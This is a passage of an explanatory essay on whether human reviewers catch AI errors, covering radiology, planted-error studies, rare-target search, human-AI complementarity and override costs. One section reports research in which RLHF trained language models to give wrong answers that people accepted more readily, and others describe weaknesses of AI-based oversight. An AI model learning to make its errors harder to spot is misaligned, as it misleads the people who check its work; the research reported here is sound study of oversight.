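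The final results were about as good as with two human readers, and the estimated reading time fell by 40%. Both methods found only about half of the cancers, because the study followed women for 39 months and included those that turned up later.

Either the AI or the first reader had flagged 65.4% of the cancers. After the pairs made their decisions, 49.2% of the cancers were still flagged. By the study's rates, the pairs spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but they also dismissed about 117 women with cancer, or one for every 33 spared. The AI had flagged 93 of these 117 women.

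Many of these vetoes were understandable. The location of the cancer was recorded for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. A reader who looked there would have found no cancer. Of the 93 cancers, 52 were found only at the next screening, about three years later, so some may have been barely visible at first.

The readers also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, and in about two-thirds of those cases they said the earlier images had affected their decision. Extra information helped the radiologists who read chest X-rays, but here it may have contributed to wrong vetoes.

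In this setting, human review mainly prevents false alarms, which spares women without cancer the anxiety and extra tests that follow a recall. But doctors also dismissed most of the AI's early warnings. Before the pairs' review, the AI and the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings or at the next one. After the review, about 8% of those cancers were still flagged.

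People also need to monitor how such a system performs across a whole hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of the same version of Google's AI at 12 NHS sites. The researchers found a distribution shift and had to adjust the score at which the AI recommends a recall. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would struggle to notice such a shift.

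### Which cancers does each miss?

A radiologist can correct an AI's misses only if the two tend to miss different cancers. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives an example in Knowable Magazine of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. He expects the radiologists to find some of the 5% that the AI misses.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 breast cancers on which a commercial AI disagreed with at least one radiologist. The AI had missed 15 and the radiologists 11. The AI's misses were much smaller, with a median size of 9 millimetres compared with 21. When 14 other radiologists looked at the images, they called the cancers that people had missed "very visible" in 26% of their readings, and those that the AI had missed in 17%. The difference in visibility could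 be due to chance, but there is no sign that the AI's misses were the more absurd ones.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a similar result. Of 95 cancers, the AI missed eight, which averaged about 10 millimetres. Fifteen, averaging 16 millimetres, were each missed by at least one human first reader. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because several of them read each case and a cancer counted as missed if any one of them missed it.

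Both studies suggest that a second human reader can find some cancers that the AI misses, but only by searching carefully, since a quick look is unlikely to reveal a faint 9-millimetre tumour. Radiologists also see sillier errors. Nina Kottler, an executive at a radiology technology company, told Knowable Magazine that one silly false alarm can lead them to dismiss the AI altogether. If so, a silly error that a doctor easily catches may still do harm later by making the doctor less willing to accept a correct warning.

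### A gorilla in a lung scan

Experts also make errors that look absurd afterwards. In an experiment that Trafton Drew and colleagues published in *Psychological Science* in 2013, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

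If an AI had overlooked the gorilla, people would probably cite the error as proof that machines don't understand what they see. The radiologists missed it because they were concentrating on something else. The gorilla had no medical importance and nobody had asked them to look for anything strange, so the result doesn't mean they would miss 83% of dangerous abnormalities.

This does raise a problem for sanity checks, because these radiologists were looking at the right part of the scan but searching for something else. A doctor who is busy checking an AI's list of nodules may not notice that the scan belongs to another patient. Doctors might do better with a separate sanity check, in which they ask only whether anything is obviously wrong.

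## Which planted errors do reviewers catch?

The consultants' wrong recommendation was plausible, and so were many of the AI results that misled radiologists. Those experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people are more likely to catch obvious errors. Researchers can test this by planting errors of different sizes in an AI's output and counting how many people notice them.

### Experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos

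In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores of an AI that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, giving 1 to 5 points for each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

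The analysis covers 26 planted errors. An error counted as caught when an expert gave it one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point agreement scale. The experts caught 44% of errors overall. The rate was 29% for errors with a two-point gap, 41% for a three-point gap and 55% for a four-point gap. The experts also wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores.

The experts failed to flag 45% of the four-point errors, which are the largest the scale allows and turn a 5 into a 1 or the reverse. They didn't necessarily believe all of these errors, because choosing the middle of the agreement scale counted as a miss. Judging teaching is also partly subjective, and the experts' own scores for the same quality typically varied by about a point before they saw the AI's scores. So even the four-point errors weren't as clearly wrong as a thousandfold overdose.

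Whether an error is obvious also depends on who is looking. One video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, which a biologist would probably notice at once. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### Hits and false alarms

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because someone who objects to everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that affect both rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct answers, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before objecting. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

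d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors the person catches, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the four-point errors, d′ is 0.13 − (−1.28), or about 1.4. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of 0.

When a person objects less readily, d′ stays the same but both rates fall. The last column of the table shows what this model predicts the experts would catch if they objected to 1% of correct scores instead of 10%.

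| Gap between planted and original score | Caught, with 10% false alarms | d′ | Predicted catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 | 6% |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 | 18% |

Suppose the AI gives 1,000 scores and 10 of them are wrong. At the rates in the study, an expert would catch four or five of the errors and object to 99 correct scores. An expert who objected less readily would object to only 10 correct scores but catch at most about two of the errors.

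About 59% of the objections in the study were justified, a share that high because planted errors made up about a quarter of the judgements in this analysis. If 1% of the scores were wrong, only about 4% of objections from reviewers with the same skill and the same criterion would be justified.

### Noticing, judging and acting

To stop an error, a person has to notice that something might be off, establish that it is wrong, and do something about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) similarly distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance. All 18 studies in its table cover reliance, but only six cover verification and two cover skepticism. A study that records only that a user followed wrong advice can't show whether the user suspected nothing or had doubts and didn't check.

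Different failures need different remedies. Blanchard and colleagues report that citing sources reduces reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make answers easier to check. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, although there is less evidence for it.

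The experts in the video study changed their own scores in only 21% of judgements on planted errors and 17% of judgements on correct scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without revising their ratings. But an expert who had already given the right score and rejected the AI's wrong one had no reason to change their own.

On the planted errors, 17% of the video experts' changes moved towards the wrong score, or about 11 of 312 judgements. Radiologists followed wrong AI results far more often. One possible reason is that the video experts had to commit to a score before they saw the AI's.

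### How harshly people judge a visible mistake

A railway safety study made the AI's errors fairly easy to notice. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 99 people looked at sequences of pictures showing people near railway tracks. Each picture appeared beside a copy in which red patches marked everyone a simulated AI had detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

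In the first experiment, people rated the AI 95 on average when it found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. So people judge an AI more harshly for absurd mistakes, but most of the drop came from missing anyone. The rating fell 29 points when the person was hard to see and only 12 more when the person was obvious.

A missed person's position mattered more than their visibility. Among the people who were harder to see, missing someone on the tracks close to the train lowered the rating to 36, while missing someone far away and off the tracks left it at 82. Participants had watched a video explaining that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't assess danger. In the second experiment, they rated false alarms, such as mistaking a safety vest for a person, fairly leniently, at 79.

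Paying more attention to misses on the tracks than to misses in the background is sensible for someone deciding whether to stop a train, but it is a bias for an engineer testing the detector, because both kinds of miss may reveal the same fault. A human checker may therefore be better at judging which errors are harmful than which ones reveal that the system is unreliable.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's bids to use the tool fell barely more after it failed on easy diagrams than after it failed on hard ones. In questionnaires before and after the task, though, people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more if they had seen it fail on easy diagrams.

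This difference was small and was only one of several outcomes the researchers tested. But Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy. An absurd error may therefore hurt people's opinion of an AI without making them much less willing to use it.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

Errors are common in most planted-error experiments, because a study with very few errors would need a huge number of trials. This is a problem because people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

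Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening, where cancer is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes the same effect in airport security officers and drivers.

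Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

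The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who keeps hearing that there was no target comes to expect none. Many people who check an AI's work get little feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the shift for them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead broaden their definition of a rare category, so a checker who rarely sees a real error might start objecting to trivial ones.

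In a game based on airport security, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that as items became rarer, detection fell steadily with the logarithm of their frequency. AI errors also come in many kinds, so even if an AI is wrong on 1% of cases, a checker may see any particular kind of absurd mistake only once in thousands of cases.

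### Does rarity hide gross errors?

If rarity only made people more reluctant to flag errors, it should do little harm when the errors are obvious. For errors with a d′ of 4, a reviewer who cut their false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would still catch about 95%, down from 99.7%. The same change would reduce the catch rate for the four-point rating errors from 55% to 18%.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, a 2013 study, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its fairly easy task may be one reason. But rarity has also increased misses even in searches for a horizontal line among vertical ones, which normally stands out immediately.

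The calculation assumes that the person is paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If a pharmacist's mind wanders during a fifth of prescriptions, the catch rate can't rise above about 80%, however absurd the overdose. Haste may also cause misses, because people who have answered "nothing there" hundreds of times can start to give that answer too quickly. They catch some of these mistakes when they are given a chance to correct their last response.

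One remedy is to make errors seem less rare. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, short bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback made people readier to report targets in the longer stretches that followed. An organisation could plant obvious errors in a checker's queue. If this only made checkers readier to report errors, it would probably increase false alarms. But it would also show the organisation how many obvious errors its checkers catch, which is hard to learn from real errors because some go unnoticed.

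### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can also change how easy an AI's errors are to see. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually as predicted by a second program called a reward model. If people approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, the model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

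Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, and people had three minutes to check each answer. The other wrote programs, which people had ten minutes to check. Training hardly improved accuracy on either task, but people accepted more of the wrong answers:

| | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
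|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

Training weakened the clues that a quick check depends on. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, and wrong programs typically failed the first test a checker wrote. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some wrong programs passed every test the checkers tried.

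*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a re-examination published in ICLR Blogposts in 2026, found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions no longer had enough text to answer them, and the reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't check the answers. Under these conditions, the model had little to learn except how to sound convincing. After the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they retrained.

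The re-examination didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues had also defended the limited information as realistic, since people often can't check an answer against a long document. So the original experiment is still evidence that this kind of training can produce errors that people find harder to spot, but its numbers are a poor guide to ordinary training. The re-examination suggests a remedy, giving graders enough information to check the answers.

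### The errors that automated checks leave behind

People and software are both best at catching large errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place, a clear one might be two swapped digits, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100%. Almost all of the 12 automated reviewers caught more errors as severity rose, and the three strongest caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones.

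For most of these systems, under 10% of objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. That figure isn't comparable with the video experts' 10%, which is the share of correct scores they objected to. The study also had no human reviewers for comparison. But it shows that automated checks can remove many obvious errors before a person sees them.

To see how this affects a human check, suppose an AI gives 10,000 right answers and 300 wrong ones, split evenly among small, medium and large errors. A person catches the small, medium and large errors at the video experts' rates for gaps of two, three and four points, respectively. An imaginary automated check removes 60% of the small errors, 80% of the medium ones and 95% of the large ones.

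| | Small | Medium | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without the automated check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Caught by a person | 29 | 41 | 55 | 125 |
| Errors left after the automated check | 40 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| Caught by a person | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |

The automated check reduces the person's catch rate from 42% to 35%. If the person still objects to 10% of the correct answers, false alarms per error caught rise from 8 to about 44. Even this is optimistic, because errors now make up only 0.6% of the answers, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

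A better model would have the same effect if it eliminated large errors first, but that doesn't always happen. A more accurate image classifier made fewer mistakes on ImageNet, but the share of its mistakes that people considered major hardly changed.

The example also assumes that people and software agree on which errors are large. Vision models have counted four legs on a five-legged dog, and four versions of GPT gave the same wrong answer about the car wash. An automated check built on a similar model might miss these errors, although most people who looked carefully would spot them. To measure what a human check adds in such cases, an experiment would have to plant errors in only a few of every thousand answers, using errors that people find obvious but other models miss.

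## Can people correct an AI that is as accurate as they are?

Planted errors show how well people spot mistakes that a researcher designed. Researchers can test whether people can correct an AI's own mistakes by giving the people and the AI the same questions and comparing their answers.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 416 paid online raters with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning and AI behaviour. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and others about whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's answer. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the committees on 62.5%, so neither was clearly the better judge.

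### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues describe what people could add with two numbers:

- opportunity = share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong
- risk = share of questions that people get wrong and the AI gets right

For Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the committees' on every question would gain 12.7 percentage points and lose 15.5, a net loss of 2.8. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would gain the 12.7 points without the loss, raising accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

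Any real selector will capture some of each:

accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity captured − risk incurred

Suppose a selector uses the human answer on two-thirds of the questions that only people get right, and on one-third of those that only the AI gets right. It would gain 8.5 points and lose 5.2, for a net gain of 3.3.

As with the image classifiers, shared errors reduce how many of the AI's mistakes people can correct. If Sonnet's mistakes and the committees' had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 21.7% (62.5% of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong) instead of 12.7%.

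*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap between AI and humans. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini beat human committees by 19 points on 952 test questions.

| | Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | Shi and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
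| Only the AI right (risk) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Neither right | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Effect of replacing the AI with people | −19.0 points | −2.8 points |
| Accuracy of a perfect selector | 77.8% | 78.0% |

A perfect selector would do equally well in both studies, but a real one would find the first harder. In the first study, the risk was about three times the opportunity, as in the opening example of an AI and its weaker checker. In the October study, risk and opportunity were nearly equal.

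### Why the selectors gained almost nothing

Shi and colleagues tried three rules for using confidence to choose between human and AI answers: take the more confident answer, use the human answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, or predict from both confidence scores which side is right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. On average, the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

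That comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which side will do better on a given set of questions. Compared with using Sonnet alone, choosing the side whose own answers agreed with each other more often raised accuracy slightly, from 67.0% to 67.9% on the study's test questions. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

The confidence scores were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters did worse on the same measure, at 64%.

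Even a good measure of the AI's confidence might not help much, because a selector also needs to know whether people would do better. Xu and colleagues report GPT-5-mini's average confidence for each kind of question:

| | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 |
| Only the AI right | 0.77 |
| Only people right | 0.65 |
| Neither right | 0.52 |

The model was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. On 122 test questions chosen for its low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the committees 35.2%, so giving all of these to people would have slightly lowered accuracy. Of the 85 questions that only people got right, the selector sent nine to people. Overall accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, which could easily be chance. Even the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers, would have raised it by only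 0.6 points.

Confidence was least useful on questions about deception, where Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In the October study, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, so asking it again would not have exposed the errors.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it, based on patterns in where people were strong in the May study. This scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. The patterns apparently didn't carry over to the new questions.

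### A case where choosing by confidence worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success in *Human-AI Complementarity*, on the single task of judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority human judgment was right on 80.6%.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people managed 71.3%. Using the human answer on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain follows from the numbers:

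(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

So the AI's low confidence picked out questions that were hard for the AI but less hard for people. Later studies mostly did not find this. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Showing raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and a version that showed everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

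### Suggestions made people worse at correcting the AI

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help designed to avoid this. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | No help | Sonnet's three answers | No help | Gemini's smaller questions |
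|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right when that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed people's overall accuracy, because people did better on questions that Sonnet got right and much worse on those it got wrong. The opportunity to correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% (20.6% of the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong). A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy might conclude that the suggestions were harmless or, in Gemini's case, even useful, while losing over a third of the corrections it employed the reviewers to make.

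Giving raters alternative answers didn't solve the problem. On some deception questions, Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which one was Sonnet's top answer.

In one example, a trading program bought shares after an insider's tip and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. Three people working alone correctly said that the report wasn't deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, and all of them said the report was deceptive. They were less confident than the first group, so they seem to have had doubts and followed the suggestion anyway.

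The study can't prove that the suggestions caused the drop, because it didn't randomly assign people to the conditions. But the drop is large, appears with both kinds of help, and matches what happened to radiologists who saw wrong AI results.

### Is a second AI a better checker?

A second AI is cheaper than a committee of three people and doesn't get bored, but it tends to fail on the same questions as the first. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between models and people. Image classifiers show a similar pattern.

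People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets. Pairing Sonnet with Gemini would have reached 74.9% accuracy if the correct answer were chosen whenever either gave it, compared with 79.1% for pairing Sonnet with people.

Other studies also find that models share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between accurate models and between models from the same developer. If that continues, a second AI will become a less independent check as both models improve.

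An AI judge may also overrate models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had one of Alibaba's Qwen models mark other models' answers. It judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias towards similar models remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

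Even so, the perfect selector scored 74.9%, about eight points above Sonnet alone, so a second model could correct many errors if someone knew when to believe it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had probably written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, didn't do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

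### Hard questions and amateur judges

These studies needed questions that models often get wrong, so they overstate how much a human could add in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues kept only question sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected others on which it scored about 96%. Human correction can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases, even a perfect selector with perfect human judges would add only one percentage point. The models in these studies were also much weaker than the best of late 2026, which would probably make fewer errors on the same questions.

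The answer keys are another source of uncertainty. The study required them to be at least 90% accurate, so they could contain nearly as many wrong labels as there were questions that only people got right. Some apparent human corrections could be cases where the AI was right and the answer key was wrong. In one set of questions, the "right" answer was whichever of two chatbot replies an earlier participant had preferred, and the raters didn't see the whole conversation.

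The October study may underestimate how well people can correct an AI, because its raters were online workers paid $15 for a session of about an hour. Specialists might have corrected more. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that on more than 2,000 written medical cases, groups that combined physicians with LLMs beat groups of only physicians or only LLMs. The October study may also overestimate human correction in most workplaces, which have one checker, because it used committees of three. On its questions about different cultures, single raters were right about 60% of the time and committees 71%.

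### Different errors are not always absurd ones

A low error correlation means that people and the AI fail on different questions, not that the AI's failures look strange. A chemist and a historian would fail on different quiz questions, and neither would necessarily notice the other's mistakes. When Sonnet was wrong, the committees were also wrong 63% of the time, so most of its errors don't count as non-human.

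Neither study sorted the AI's errors by how obvious they were, but both looked at the questions on which people and the AI disagreed. Many of the errors that people avoided were subtle. In the May study, one set of factual questions had 12 that only people got right. All 12 were simple searches, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, where a wrong title looks as plausible as the right one until someone looks it up.

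The format of the test also helped show when people were more likely than Sonnet to be right. The questions about cultures asked whether each of several answers was true, and nearly always exactly one was. Among the questions where the committee and Sonnet disagreed, the committee was right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right on 133 and the committee on 20. Using the human answer only when Sonnet marked more than one would have gotten 73 more questions right than Sonnet alone, a gain of about six points on this set. The gain might be smaller elsewhere because the researchers found the pattern in the same data, but software could apply the rule without a person having to notice that Sonnet's answers were absurd.

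The deception tasks in the May study look more promising. People noticed an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, and tricks that resembled everyday fraud, which GPT-5-mini had missed. But on the set that included the fraud-like tricks, people answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 42% of the time. They recognised some kinds of bad behaviour, missed others, and sometimes saw bad behaviour where there was none.

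The household robot test is the closest either study comes to showing a useful sanity check. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out. They also refused 15 safe ones that Sonnet had correctly accepted. A committee that could only veto would have prevented about three unsafe actions for every unnecessary refusal. For Gemini, the figures were 20 and 14. Some of the labels are debatable, including one under which the robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance. People also judged these instructions without AI help. On the more detailed unsafe plans, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's.

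## When a human check is worth its cost

The household robot test suggests that a human veto can stop more bad answers than good ones. Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on how often the AI makes gross errors, how much harm each one does, and how much time and money checking takes.

### A formula for sanity checks

On average, a sanity check gains or loses this much per case:

net gain = g × d × L − c − r × w × H

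- g = share of cases in which the AI makes a gross error
- d = share of those errors that the checker catches
- L = loss avoided by catching one
- c = cost of one check
- r = share of cases that the AI gets right
- w = share of right answers that the checker wrongly overrides
- H = harm done by each wrong override

A human check is worthwhile if the losses it prevents (g × d × L) exceed the cost of checking plus the expected harm from wrongly overriding the AI.

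Suppose an AI settles insurance claims and gets 1% of them wrong. A tenth of its errors are gross, such as paying for a car when the customer lost a bicycle, and each of these costs $10,000. A person glances at every claim, which costs $2, and catches 90% of the gross errors. The person also overrides 0.05% of the right answers, at a cost of $1,000 each time. The net gain per claim is:

0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 − 2 − 0.99 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 9 − 2 − 0.495 ≈ $6.50

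The table changes one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Net gain per claim |
|---|---|
| None | $6.50 |
| Checker catches 55% of gross errors | $3.00 |
| Checker overrides 1% of right answers | −$2.90 |
| Gross errors are ten times rarer | −$1.60 |

The break-even rate of gross errors is 2.495 ÷ 9,000, or just under 0.03% (about one claim in 3,600). A real check would probably stop being worth its cost at a higher error rate than that, since people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

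The formula also shows how likely a gross error must be to justify a veto. If that probability is p, a veto is worthwhile when p × 10,000 is more than (1 − p) × 1,000, which happens when p is above about 9%. A checker who waits until they are sure will therefore let through too many gross errors.

Suppose the same person does a full review instead. They are right on 95% of claims and their answer always overrides the AI's, so accuracy falls from 99% to 95%. In the terms of the studies by Shi and colleagues, the risk is much larger than the opportunity. If each ordinary error costs $1,000, errors cost $19 per claim with the AI alone, including $10 from gross errors. The sanity check reduces the total to $12.50, including the cost of the check. Full review raises the total to $50, even if the person works for free and never makes a gross error. Full review would beat the sanity check only if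 a gross error cost more than about $385,000.

### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about when a person should overrule a formula long before modern AI. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules on questions such as whether a released prisoner would reoffend. The rules were seldom worse and often better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a later review of 136 such comparisons. The rules were better than people by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

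Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Take 100 prisoners who are identical on every factor the formula uses, 30 of whom will reoffend. If the score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, the best single prediction for the group is 30%. As long as the future resembles the past, a formula can get that number from counts of past cases. Someone who has only the same information can't do better on average, except by luck.

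To beat the formula, a person needs information that the formula doesn't use. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on past Fridays predicts that he will probably go this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

A broken leg differs somewhat from a gross error. The formula's prediction of 90% is sensible given its data, so a person would need the extra fact to see anything wrong with it, as the radiologists did when the patient's history changed the meaning of an X-ray. By contrast, a checker can see that a car is the wrong compensation for a bicycle just by comparing the payment with the claim.

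Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice real broken legs, but he didn't think this gave them a general licence to overrule the formula, since anyone can say that a case is different. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," and proposed recording what happens whenever a clinician makes that claim, then ignoring the clinician if the formula still does better in those cases.

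### How overrides have worked out in practice

Researchers have since kept this kind of score in several workplaces. Most of their evidence is about full review, not sanity checks.

In hiring, the results mostly favour the formula. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a job test that sorted applicants for low-skilled service work into three groups increased the average time new employees stayed by about 15% across 15 firms. Managers could still hire someone from a lower group when a better-scoring applicant was available. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who appeared to do this more often made worse hires on average.

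Bail decisions are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in a large American city. They estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share as each judge did. This separates a judge's skill at prediction from the judge's leniency.

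The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

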